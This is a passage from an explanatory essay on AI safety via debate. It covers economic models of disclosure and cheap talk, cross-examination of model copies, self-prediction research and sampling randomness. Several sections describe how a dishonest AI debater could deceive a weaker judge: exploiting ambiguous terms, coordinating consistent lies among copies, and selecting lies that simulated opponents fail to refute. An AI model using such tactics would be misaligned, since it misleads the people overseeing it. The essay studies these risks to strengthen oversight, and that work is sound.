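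Demougin and Fluet also found that a burden of proof may not arise on its own. Suppose producing the second file costs something. If the court presumes against a silent defendant, a defendant with good evidence will pay to show it, so silence becomes a bad sign and the presumption is justified. If the court makes no such presumption, a defendant has no reason to pay, so silence means little and the court's leniency looks justified too. Both situations are equilibria. Demougin and Fluet suggest either telling courts where to put the burden or letting the judge announce during the trial how they will rule if no more evidence appears.

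An AI judge could make the same kind of announcement between turns, for example by saying that it will rule against delivery unless somebody produces a stock report. A debater who has a report that supports delivery would then have a reason to show it, but a debater who lacks the report still couldn't produce it.

### Claims that nobody can prove

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that nobody can verify and that don't themselves affect the speaker's payoff. Such statements can still carry information if the speaker partly wants what the listener wants. For example, a minister's adviser may want a somewhat larger budget than the minister does but still want it to reflect real needs.

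*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) describes a decision-maker who consults two such experts in turn, both of whom know the relevant fact exactly. In this basic version, no equilibrium reveals everything. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the latter case, an extended debate with a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

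*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that when the unknown has several dimensions, a decision-maker can usually learn the whole truth from two experts, however strongly their interests differ from the decision-maker's. The method is to ask each expert about the dimension on which that expert has no reason to mislead. For example, if one adviser wants to spend more but doesn't care where the money goes, and another cares about the region but not the total, the decision-maker can ask the first where to spend and the second how much. This fails when the experts' biases point in exactly opposite directions, because both are then trustworthy about the same dimension and neither about the other.

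A judge does even worse with two debaters who care only about winning. If the judge can't check anything they say, the judge learns nothing useful from them even when both know the answer, as with the coin that is never revealed. Their possible statements and payoffs are the same whether the true answer is yes or no. In a zero-sum game, each side can guarantee itself a fixed chance of winning, and these chances add up to 100%. The debater arguing for "yes" must therefore win just as often when "yes" is false as when it is true.

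Cheap talk is even harder when the experts make different errors in what they observe. If both experts know a fact exactly, a contradiction proves that one of them lied. But if each is independently right about a yes-or-no fact 90% of the time, they will contradict each other 18% of the time even when both are honest, so the decision-maker can't treat disagreement as proof of lying. In models where experts with such errors speak in turn, full revelation is impossible, but partial revelation is possible if the experts are biased in opposite directions and everyone knows how the errors arise.

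*Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) studies two partially informed experts whose biases are also private. A decision-maker who is worried enough about extreme bias may do better with one expert than with two. Hidden bias matters less in a debate with assigned sides, because the judge knows which side each debater must argue, but the debaters may still be only partially informed.

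Debaters who know different things can occasionally inform a judge better than debaters who know the same things, even when nobody can prove anything. Suppose the answer is "yes" exactly when two coins landed differently, and each debater has seen one coin. They report simultaneously, and neither knows which report would favour its side, so neither gains by lying. If both tell the truth, the judge can work out the answer. If both debaters have seen both coins, the judge learns nothing useful. The example is fragile, because the debaters who have seen only one coin also lose nothing by lying.

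Lying may also reduce an advocate's payoff, through a penalty from the judge or the effort of fabricating something plausible. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two perfectly informed senders with opposed interests, whose payoffs fall further the bigger the lie they tell. They still convey only part of their information, so penalties for lying don't fully replace proof even when both sides know everything.

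### Advocates who choose what to look for

The discussion so far has assumed that each advocate either has the evidence or doesn't. But AI debaters with search tools decide what to look for, as litigants do, and may prefer to leave some evidence undiscovered.

Gentzkow and Kamenica, in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), studied advocates who start out equally ignorant and choose which public tests to run. They found that competition can't leave the decision-maker with less information than collusion would, provided that each advocate can add enough information alone, whatever tests the others run, to reach any possible result that is more informative.

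For example, suppose a judge rules for whichever side looks more likely, and the tests so far put Yes at 80%. The advocate for No is certain to lose if testing stops now, but would have a 20% chance of winning if a decisive test were run, so it will order that test if it can. The advocate for Yes will do the same whenever Yes is behind, so the advocates keep testing until the judge knows the answer.

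A debater who can't open the company's files can't order the decisive test, so the condition fails and a losing debater may have nothing to add. Li and Norman, in *On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders* (2018), found that an extra advocate can reduce the information revealed if the advocates move in turn instead of simultaneously, if they can't correlate their tests freely, or if they randomise. In most debates, the advocates do move in turn, and the second debater sees what the first has said. Debaters could easily be unable to correlate their tests freely when they run separate searches and can't build on each other's results.

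The cost of finding evidence also matters. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) models two equally informed advocates who pay to keep information flowing to a voter. The advocate with the higher cost is less likely to win, and the best burden of proof favours that advocate. If one advocate is privately informed instead, the voter's beliefs can move only so far, however much information comes out. The voter has to consider both the information and why the informed advocate is still paying.

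Giving an advocate a new way to attack can also lead it to look for less evidence. In an example from *Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021), a patient sues after a treatment goes wrong. Half of such patients have old medical records, which may reveal a condition that would explain the harm without negligence. The patient hides a damaging record, but the defence finds an existing record 70% of the time. The court reaches the wrong verdict in 20.9% of cases.

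Fluet and Lanzi then let the defence question the patient about hidden records. This is ordinary courtroom questioning, with no earlier copy of the witness to consult. The questions always expose a patient who is hiding something but can also make an honest patient look evasive. If the defence kept searching for records as before, the error rate would stay at 20.9%. Instead, it stops searching because questioning takes less effort. Knowing this, the court becomes more suspicious of patients who produce no record, and the defence can get away with a style of questioning that makes 92.3% of honest patients look evasive. The error rate rises to 33.4%.

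Self-play training could teach debaters something similar. If casting doubt on the opponent wins as often as finding the stock report, a debater has little reason to search for the report. The model can't establish whether real debaters learn this, so that would have to be tested empirically.

### What carries over to AI debate

The economic results make different demands on what the advocates know and can prove:

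| Result | What the advocates must know | What they must be able to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts: opposed interests can inform even a naive judge | Whoever a piece of evidence favours must have it | Everything relevant |
| Lipman and Seppi: the last unrefuted claim is true | The debater who prefers the truth must know it | Enough to refute each false claim |
| Krishna and Morgan and Battaglini: experts can reveal everything | Both must observe exactly the same thing | Nothing, but they must share some interests with the judge |
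| Gentzkow and Kamenica: competition can't reduce information | Both start equally ignorant and can add any useful test | Test results, which are public |
| Shin: the judge can use unequal knowledge | One may be much better informed | Whatever they choose to show |

Only the cheap-talk results strictly need the debaters to have identical information, and those results don't apply to debaters who care only about winning. When facts are provable, the honest debater only needs to be able to refute the lie. Shin's result is the one that still holds when knowledge is one-sided, but it requires the judge to understand the situation.

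These models assume a rational judge who knows the structure of the game and, in Shin's case, roughly how likely each side is to have the evidence. But the judge in an AI debate is a person or a weaker model who may have no idea whether a debater was given the stock report. Fluet and Lanzi note that disclosure models also treat the meaning of each piece of evidence as common knowledge, but a weaker judge might see the memo and not realise that part number 31 is the pump.

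Economists who rule out forgery are thinking of evidence like sealed documents. A language model can easily make up a memo, so the results about provable facts apply only to what the judge can confirm, such as a verified quotation.

Equilibrium is a further assumption, because debaters in training learn from the verdicts they happen to receive. If an early judge never penalizes silence, debaters may never learn to produce evidence that takes effort to find, and the judge may never get a reason to change. This is Demougin and Fluet's lenient court, and more training would not necessarily fix it.

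AI debate has one advantage over a courtroom. A court often has to guess whether a litigant has seen a document, but a company that runs both debaters can log every file each of them opens and show the log to the judge. If the judge sees that Yes opened the stock report but never mentions it, the judge can reason like the buyer of the used car and assume the worst. The judge can't tell from the log whether Yes noticed the pump.

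## Cross-examination: predicting the answers of a copy

In late 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran debates in which people stood in for AI systems, and revised the rules whenever a dishonest player found a reliable way to win. They added cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explicitly assume equal knowledge in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). They argue that cross-examination works partly because the debaters are copies of each other, so "they know everything the other knows".

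### A word with two meanings

The debates used short, tricky physics problems. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. But dishonest debaters repeatedly avoided refutation by changing what their words meant.

In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. This plausible argument relies on two meanings of "the iceberg". If it means only the ice, the displacement increases, but the tub doesn't overflow because the ice only fills space below the waterline that the air used to fill. If it means the ice and the air together, a larger displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement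 doesn't change. The dishonest debater uses the first meaning when the honest debater challenges the increase, and the second when the honest debater challenges the overflow.

The honest debater could explain all this, but each argument is limited to 250 characters, and in practice the explanation didn't reliably work. The judge can't rule against whoever is ambiguous either, because the limit makes the honest debater ambiguous too. Asking the opponent which meaning they intend is enough when there are only two meanings, but not when defining a concept takes more text than the judge can read.

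### How the rule works

Cross-examination goes like this:

1. The asker picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it, of at most 200 characters.
2. The organisers make a copy of the debater who wrote that text, as that debater was immediately after writing it.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters, knowing nothing about the debate since then.
4. The asker can repeat the question a moderate number of times, such as ten. The copies can't communicate with each other.
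5. The asker chooses which answer to show the judge, and shows it in place of an argument.

With a language model, making the copy is easy. The organisers cut off the model's context at the earlier point and run it again.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy doesn't know which part of its argument the honest debater is about to attack. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater challenges the step from displacement to overflow. If it answers "both", the honest debater points out that the air escapes rather than sinking lower. If it refuses to answer, the honest debater can quote the refusal to show that it is being evasive.

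The honest debater can read the answer before choosing what to challenge, so it doesn't have to predict anything here. It has to predict answers when there is far too much to ask about.

### One false step in a very long computation

Suppose the dishonest debater falsely claims that a computation of 2ⁿ steps ends in state C. A state is everything in the computer's memory at one moment, and here it is too big for the judge to read. The dishonest debater describes the states at the start, halfway point and end. If those descriptions were exact, the honest debater could narrow the dispute to a single step by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting example.

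This soon stops working when the descriptions are vague. By the second round, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague, and each description may fit exponentially many exact states. The dishonest debater can then choose whichever middle state suits the half being challenged, just as it chose a meaning for "the iceberg".

Barnes and colleagues' solution is to question a copy from the start of the game, before any of this arguing. The honest debater can ask it for one bit of the memory at one moment, such as bit 700 after 5,000 steps. Suppose that for every such question there is an answer that the copy would give more than half the time. Together these answers amount to a complete record of the computation, S, although nobody has ever written it down. The argument then runs as follows:

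1. The honest debater is a copy of the dishonest one, so it knows what S contains without asking.
2. S starts correctly and ends in the wrong state, so it contains at least one false step. The honest debater challenges a half that contains one, and repeats this until the dispute is about a single step.
3. That step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. The dishonest debater has to say what they are.
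4. If the bits match S, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If a bit doesn't match S, the honest debater asks the copy for that bit until it gives a contradictory answer, and shows this to the judge.

Repeated asking makes the last move very reliable. If the copy gives the contradictory answer with a chance of 0.6, the probability of getting it at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. (Choosing the best of several answers also has a cost: an honest debater who misspeaks 5% of the time would do so at least once in ten tries 40% of the time.)

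Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. A debater can't read out an exponentially long proof, but the copy's answers can replace it, and the judge only needs to see one mistake. The copy resembles the forgetful player in the older complexity results because it can't adjust its answers to later events.

In later theoretical work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a recursive form of cross-examination to prove that a judge can decide a debate after reading very little of it. One debater performs a computation and the other verifies a single step, which helps only if the second debater can tell which step to verify. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists cross-examination among protocols that are "insufficient in at least some way". One of its open problems is how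 to add counterarguments and cross-examination to prover-estimator debate without losing the protection against obfuscated arguments.

### What fails when the honest debater mispredicts

Choosing which half to challenge is the step that needs equal knowledge. Suppose each state has a million bits and, at the halfway point, S differs from the correct state in exactly one. Every later step follows correctly from that wrong bit and leads to the wrong final state, so the only mistake is in the first half.

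If the honest debater can predict the copy's answers, it knows about the wrong bit and challenges the first half. Otherwise, it has to find the wrong bit by questioning the copy, even if it knows the correct state perfectly. Asking about ten random bits gives it a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the error. It would probably conclude that the first half is correct and challenge the second, which the dishonest debater can defend truthfully.

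These errors compound over a long debate. An honest debater that picks the right half 95% of the time would get through all 40 halvings of a trillion-step computation only 13% of the time. But it would get through four rounds 81% of the time, so a debate of ordinary length can tolerate some bad predictions.

The final move still mostly works, because only a few bits are in dispute by then and the honest debater can ask the copy about each one. The debater could also ask more questions earlier on instead of relying as much on prediction, since cross-examination happens outside the main debate and doesn't use the judge's time. It's probably impractical to ask about a million bits at every halving, but it's easy to ask what an opponent means by each of twelve key terms.

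Observing a copy's answers helps less when the opponent is hiding something. In the warehouse example, the honest debater hasn't seen the memo that says the pump is out of stock, but it can ask copies of its opponent how many pumps are in the warehouse. If the opponent hasn't settled on a lie, one copy might say 12 and another 40, and the honest debater can show the judge that the answers conflict. But cross-examination catches inconsistency, so if every copy says 12, the honest debater has no contradiction to show and the memo can stay hidden. The honest debater also has to think to ask about stock.

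Copies with the same documents can also fail to predict each other's answers, since each debater has an incentive to use its hidden reasoning on its own case and may never work out the details of its opponent's. Letting the debaters share internal activations might help.

Perfect prediction isn't always enough, either. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, so the debaters had identical knowledge. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. Cross-examination wouldn't have helped much, because Barnes already knew what both sides would say and still didn't know which claim to challenge.

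### Copies that have to agree without being predictable

Barnes and colleagues had their own worry about cross-examination. A dishonest debater's copies need to give consistent answers, or the honest debater will quote the contradiction. But the honest debater is also a copy, and if it can predict those answers, it will know where to attack.

Barnes and colleagues compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies of each other, teammates have to play the same move or lose, and neither team can communicate in secret. If a team settles on rock, its opponents can predict this and play paper, but if teammates each choose at random, they match only a third of the time. They think the game-theoretic version of cross-examination has no equilibrium, and that training on it could produce strange or unstable behaviour.

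The liar has this problem because both debaters know the same things, and a private fact could solve it. If all the liar's copies had read a memo that the opponent hadn't, each could use the last digit of the memo's reference number to choose among ten false stories. The copies would all tell the same story, and the opponent couldn't predict which one.

Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes for the human experiments. In one, good-faith backtracking, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can stop the debate. The players return to the earlier round, the opponent confirms how they would have answered there, and they replay the debate from that point. This requires good faith, since a losing player could otherwise keep backtracking forever. The players also have to communicate honestly outside the debate to get close to knowing everything the other knows,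 whereas copies supposedly have equal knowledge from the start. If the players then finish without backtracking, each could predict the answers that mattered.

The other substitute, which they hadn't tested, uses teams of two:

1. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate.
2. If debater A suspects that B has changed an answer to suit later events, B's partner reads the debate up to the earlier point and answers the same question.
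3. A's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from B's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for A's team.

For this, A only needs to notice that B's answer looks different from what B's partner would say, and doesn't have to predict B exactly. But a random guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose has a reason to challenge even if B has changed nothing.

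### Can a model predict its own answers?

An honest debater that predicts a copy of its opponent is predicting what it would say itself in the opponent's place. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of this ability in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the output it would produce, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the model on the prompt to check its answer.

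Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After fine-tuning on examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict each other. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model trained on the same examples, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, as Llama was right about GPT-4o only 36.6% of the time. More training examples didn't close the gap.

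Cross-examination also requires the honest debater to know how likely each answer is. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer will be "a". In one such test, fine-tuning cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, even though the training examples contained only its most likely answers. GPT-4o's predictions also partly adjusted when further training changed its behaviour, matching the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

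These results are encouraging for questions about a single bit, but accuracy near 50% is far too low for 40 halvings in a row. The models also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Fine-tuning the models to predict their own outputs didn't clearly improve their ability to coordinate with copies of themselves, which a lying debater would need to do.

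In the test closest to cross-examination, models predicted whether a model would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, against a 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Follow-up answers were fairly predictable, and being the same model gave no advantage.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that, to count as introspecting, a model should report its own state better than another model with the same external information. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found such an advantage. After training, models explained their own internal computations better than other models did, even more capable ones. Explanations were also better when the explaining model was more similar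 to the one it explained. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey describes the objection that this similarity accounts for the whole advantage in self-prediction, since a model is most similar to itself.

This objection matters much less for debate. The honest debater needs accurate predictions, whether they come from introspection or resemblance. If they come from resemblance, a copy of the opponent is still the best choice.

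Newer experiments differ on how large the advantage is. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models predicted themselves better on average than other models did, without any special training. The models named a particular word from the start of their future output 38% to 60% of the time. In another task, a model wrote indirect clues to a secret word and a fresh copy had to guess it. Every model succeeded more than 90% of the time, which shows that copies can understand each other's hints but gives little evidence of which models know themselves best.

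Models do worse at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a simple maths problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that it wouldn't change their answers. It changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini's in all ten. In a coding task, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that it would use certain built-in functions, but did so in only one of five runs.

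Zeng and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so they show which mistakes would matter in a debate but not how often models make them. Suppose an honest debater expects a contradictory answer 92% of the time and the true rate is 20%. In ten tries, it still has an 89% chance of getting that answer at least once. But a debater that wrongly expects no change may never ask the question.

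Training can improve models' predictions of their own behaviour, though not necessarily by giving them special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of naturally occurring oddities in models' behaviour and tested what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained on these experiments became much better at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour, including on prompts from a new source. Zeng and colleagues also improved models' self-predictions through training, but concluded from tests across different models that the gains were not direct evidence of introspection.

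In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often each would do things like give in to pushback or lie under pressure, and found even less self-knowledge. They measured how well the predictions tracked actual behaviour on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models' descriptions of themselves scored 0.04, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" scored higher, at 0.28, and the average of other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. Frontier models were no better at describing themselves than smaller ones.

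Models also described themselves as better behaved than AI agents in general. An honest debater predicting how its copy would lie could therefore underestimate the copy's dishonesty. On the lying test, predictions from the exact questions scored 0.20 when the question was about the model itself and 0.37 when it was about AI agents in general. Asking the honest debater what a typical dishonest debater would say may be better.

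Unlike the models in Binder and colleagues' experiments, a real debater could use its hidden reasoning to write out the opponent's full answer before predicting anything about it. To do this, it would need the opponent's context. Binder and colleagues always gave the predicting model the whole prompt, but a debater that hasn't seen the warehouse memo would be simulating an opponent that hasn't seen it either. It would probably predict an honest "I don't know" from a copy that is about to say 12.

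## Sampling randomness: two runs of one model

A language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs with the same weights and prompt can recall different facts and find different flaws. In the warehouse example, both debaters have read the memo, but by chance alone, only one might spot the missing pump in it.

### How chance gets in

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. If "compare" has a 70% chance and "skim" a 30% chance at temperature 1, those chances become 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5, and 60% and 40% at temperature 2. At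 temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token.

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so one token sampled early can change a whole run. Hidden reasoning gives two runs more opportunity to diverge, because a debater may generate thousands of tokens before its first argument, and each run builds on reasoning that is not shared with the other.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the tenth king of Nepal wrong when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, it listed the kings in order and reached the right name. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the researchers supplied the other facts it had recalled, so recalling the earlier kings seems to have helped it recall the tenth.

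Runs in which the model recalls a false fact are less likely to reach the right answer. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 1,000 short factual questions and checked the facts the model recalled along the way. When all of these facts were correct, 41.4% of runs ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more false recollections and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared runs on the same question.

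*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives evidence that longer reasoning doesn't always drive two copies of a model further apart. Each of 13 models answered every question eight times at temperature 1. Models trained to reason were more consistent with reasoning switched on, and there were more questions that they got right on nearly every attempt. The larger Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to think step by step, got more questions right at least once but fewer of them reliably. So for simple facts, reasoning probably brings two copies of a current model closer together. Two runs could still easily diverge when looking for a flaw in a long argument, because there are many more places to start.

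Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness but doesn't solve the problem, because a fact outside the model's most likely output is then missing every time. The two debaters' outputs can also still differ, because each is prompted to defend a different side.

### Facts that turn up sometimes and facts that never do

Let p be the chance that a single run brings up a particular fact or finds a particular flaw. If p is between 0 and 1, a debater that misses it has done so by chance, and another run might include it. If p is 0, no run will produce it, so the debater is ignorant of it for the purposes of the debate.

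One debate can't distinguish these cases, and a few runs often can't either. If 30% of runs find a flaw, eight runs in a row will all miss it about 6% of the time. Even 1,000 failures in a row show only that p is probably below about 0.3%.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when the model also had to assign the true answer a probability below 1%.

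In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. It strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine also called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, but the model never gave that answer in 1,000 samples. It did answer just "Volvo". A fact can therefore be in the weights that both debaters share and still have a p of practically zero for both.

Those were small models. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that the models encoded 95% to 98% of them, meaning they could supply the fact when shown the passage leading up to it. But they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. A model counted as recalling a fact only if it was right more than half the time on each of four versions of a question, so these failures include many facts that the model would recall in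 some runs.

Rare facts were especially hard to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read pages. Without reasoning, however, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A debater is therefore more likely to miss a refutation that depends on an obscure fact, even when both debaters have stored that fact.

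The models were better at recognising facts than at producing them. When a question reversed the order in which the source had presented a fact, they often couldn't produce the answer, but had no extra difficulty picking it out of four options. This should help an honest debater check what its opponent says. It helps much less with noticing what the opponent has left out, because nothing in the debate prompts the debater to recall the missing fact.

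Omissions seem to be harder to catch in practice. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it, and ran the papers through eleven AI reviewing set-ups. All eleven missed the same seven errors, and all of these were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and none of the set-ups flagged its absence.

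### What more attempts buy

If attempts are independent and each finds a flaw with chance p, the chance that at least one of k attempts finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.3, this gives 30% for one attempt and 94% for eight. With p = 0, it gives 0% for any number of attempts.

The formula applies to one flaw at a time. In each row of this invented example, a single attempt finds 30% of the flaws on average, but the flaws differ in how hard they are to find.

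| How hard the flaws are | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.3 | 30% | 51% | 76% | 94% |
| Half have p = 0.6, half have p = 0 | 30% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| 30% have p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) applies the formula to searches for security flaws. It calculates the result for each flaw separately and then averages the results, because putting the average p into the formula gives too optimistic a result whenever some flaws are harder to find than others.

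Attempts that influence each other also do worse than the formula predicts. A debater that writes eight drafts in one chain of thought might misread the memo in the first draft and carry the mistake into the other seven. If all eight attempts always succeed or fail together, they are no more likely to include a success than a single attempt.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured uneven difficulty and dependence between runs separately, using a log in which a small Llama model attempted 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Differences in difficulty between problems produced a correlation of about 0.40 between attempts. The remaining correlation between attempts at the same problem was only about 0.0007. At least for this model, fresh runs from one prompt therefore behave almost like independent draws. The formula should work for a single flaw if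 you use that flaw's own p, although nobody running a debate knows that value.

Uneven difficulty makes a large difference in real searches for errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 scientific papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one attempt and 37.8% in four. The formula with p = 0.184 predicts 56% for four attempts.

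More recent models show the same pattern on programming tasks. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 37.9% of 29 game-programming tasks on its first attempt, 58.6% within two attempts and 62.1% within three. The formula predicts 61% within two attempts and 76% within three. The model solved ten tasks every time, solved eight once or twice, and never solved the other eleven. *Bank-World* (2026) reports eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. A Gemini model solved 19 tasks in some attempts but not others, and never solved the other six. Claude Opus solved eleven tasks in some attempts but not others, never solved eight, and solved six every time.

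These tasks aren't debates, but they suggest that chance still matters a good deal for current systems. Chance decided the outcome of 28% of the game tasks, and of 76% and 44% of the banking tasks.

### Choosing the lie that opponents miss

A dishonest debater that writes only one argument relies on its opponent overlooking the flaw. It could instead write many arguments, test each against simulated opponents, and use the one whose flaw they miss most often. These simulations can be very accurate if the real opponent is a copy of the debater with the same context.

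How much the liar gains depends on how much its lies differ in how often opponents would refute them. Suppose it has ten lies and 70% of opponents would refute each one. If it tests each lie against three simulated opponents, there is about a one in four chance that at least one lie survives all three. That lie survived by luck, and the real opponent, which is a fresh run, still has a 70% chance of refuting it.

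Suppose that 90% of opponents would refute most lies, but one lie in ten has a subtle flaw that only 10% of opponents would notice. A lie picked at random succeeds 18% of the time. If the liar writes sixteen drafts, there is an 81% chance that at least one has such a flaw, and testing each draft against eight simulated opponents would almost always be enough to identify it. This selection takes 128 simulated replies and raises the liar's success rate to about 75%, because the liar can deliberately exploit a weakness that exists in most runs.

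Best-of-N sampling does something similar from outside the debater. The system draws N arguments and a scoring model keeps the best. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this method on questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. The scoring model kept the argument that seemed most likely to persuade a judge.

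When both debaters were copies of one model with the same sampling budget, this selection helped the honest side more, and judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. With the best of 16 arguments for each side, AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time. They did so 54% of the time under consultancy, where a single adviser selects its arguments and nobody replies. Increasing N in consultancy helped advisers defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, so accuracy fell.

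These results suggest that selection is fairly safe when both sides have it and dangerous when only one does. But consultancy removes the opponent, which is a bigger change than giving the opponent fewer drafts. Khan and colleagues also selected for what would please a judge. A liar that selects for what its opponent will miss might do considerably better, even against an opponent with the same budget.

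### Remedies and their costs

An obvious remedy is to give both debaters the same sampling budget. In the example with sixteen drafts, the liar succeeds 75% of the time against an opponent that attempts one reply. If the honest debater makes eight independent attempts and can use any flaw it finds, the liar's success rate falls to 35%. It falls to 15% with sixteen attempts and 3% with thirty-two. More attempts keep lowering the rate as long as p is above zero.

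Drafts could be hard to count fairly because a debater can write and discard arguments inside its hidden reasoning, which a limit on submitted drafts would miss. A limit on the total tokens each side may generate would work better, though it would also restrict debaters who need the space for honest work.

The honest debater must also recognise which of its attempts has found a real flaw. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right place to click on a screen. Counting a task as solved if any of eight attempts was right raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over a single best guess, but choosing the most central of the eight points changed it by only −1.4 to +0.3 points. *Inside-Out* found a similar pattern on factual questions. The models' single best guesses were right 21.2% of the time. Taking the most common answer raised this only to 22.0%, while a perfect checker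 choosing among all the samples would have raised it to 44.3%.

This is much less of a problem when the flaw is a checkable fact. The honest debater can check whether the pump's part number appears in both the memo and the order form, so only one of its sixteen attempts needs to find the flaw. If the flaw is a subtle weakness in an argument, the debater might find it and still submit a worse objection.

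Organisers could also add several independent critics, but extra copies of the same model may not contribute much. Litvak reran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors. This is surprising because the models in Son and colleagues' experiment rarely found the same errors from one run to the next. One possible explanation is that newer reviewers make far more comments in a single run. GPT-5.5, the best of Litvak's reviewers, made about 51 comments per paper, so it may have had little left to find. Litvak also didn't vary the temperature.

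Using different models added much more. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial reviewing tools brought the total to 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also found that three models overlapped only partly, with all three flagging about 32% of everything that at least one of them flagged. But adding reviewers doesn't always add much independence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

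Running extra critics is cheap. A GPT-5.5 review in Litvak's test cost about $0.30 per paper, so eight would cost about $2.40. False objections could be a bigger problem. Only 6.1% of the errors that o3 reported in Son and colleagues' study matched a known one, or about fifteen unmatched reports for each match. A judge who can't evaluate most objections alone could easily miss the real one in such a list. Litvak didn't measure false objections, so it isn't clear how much newer models have improved on this.

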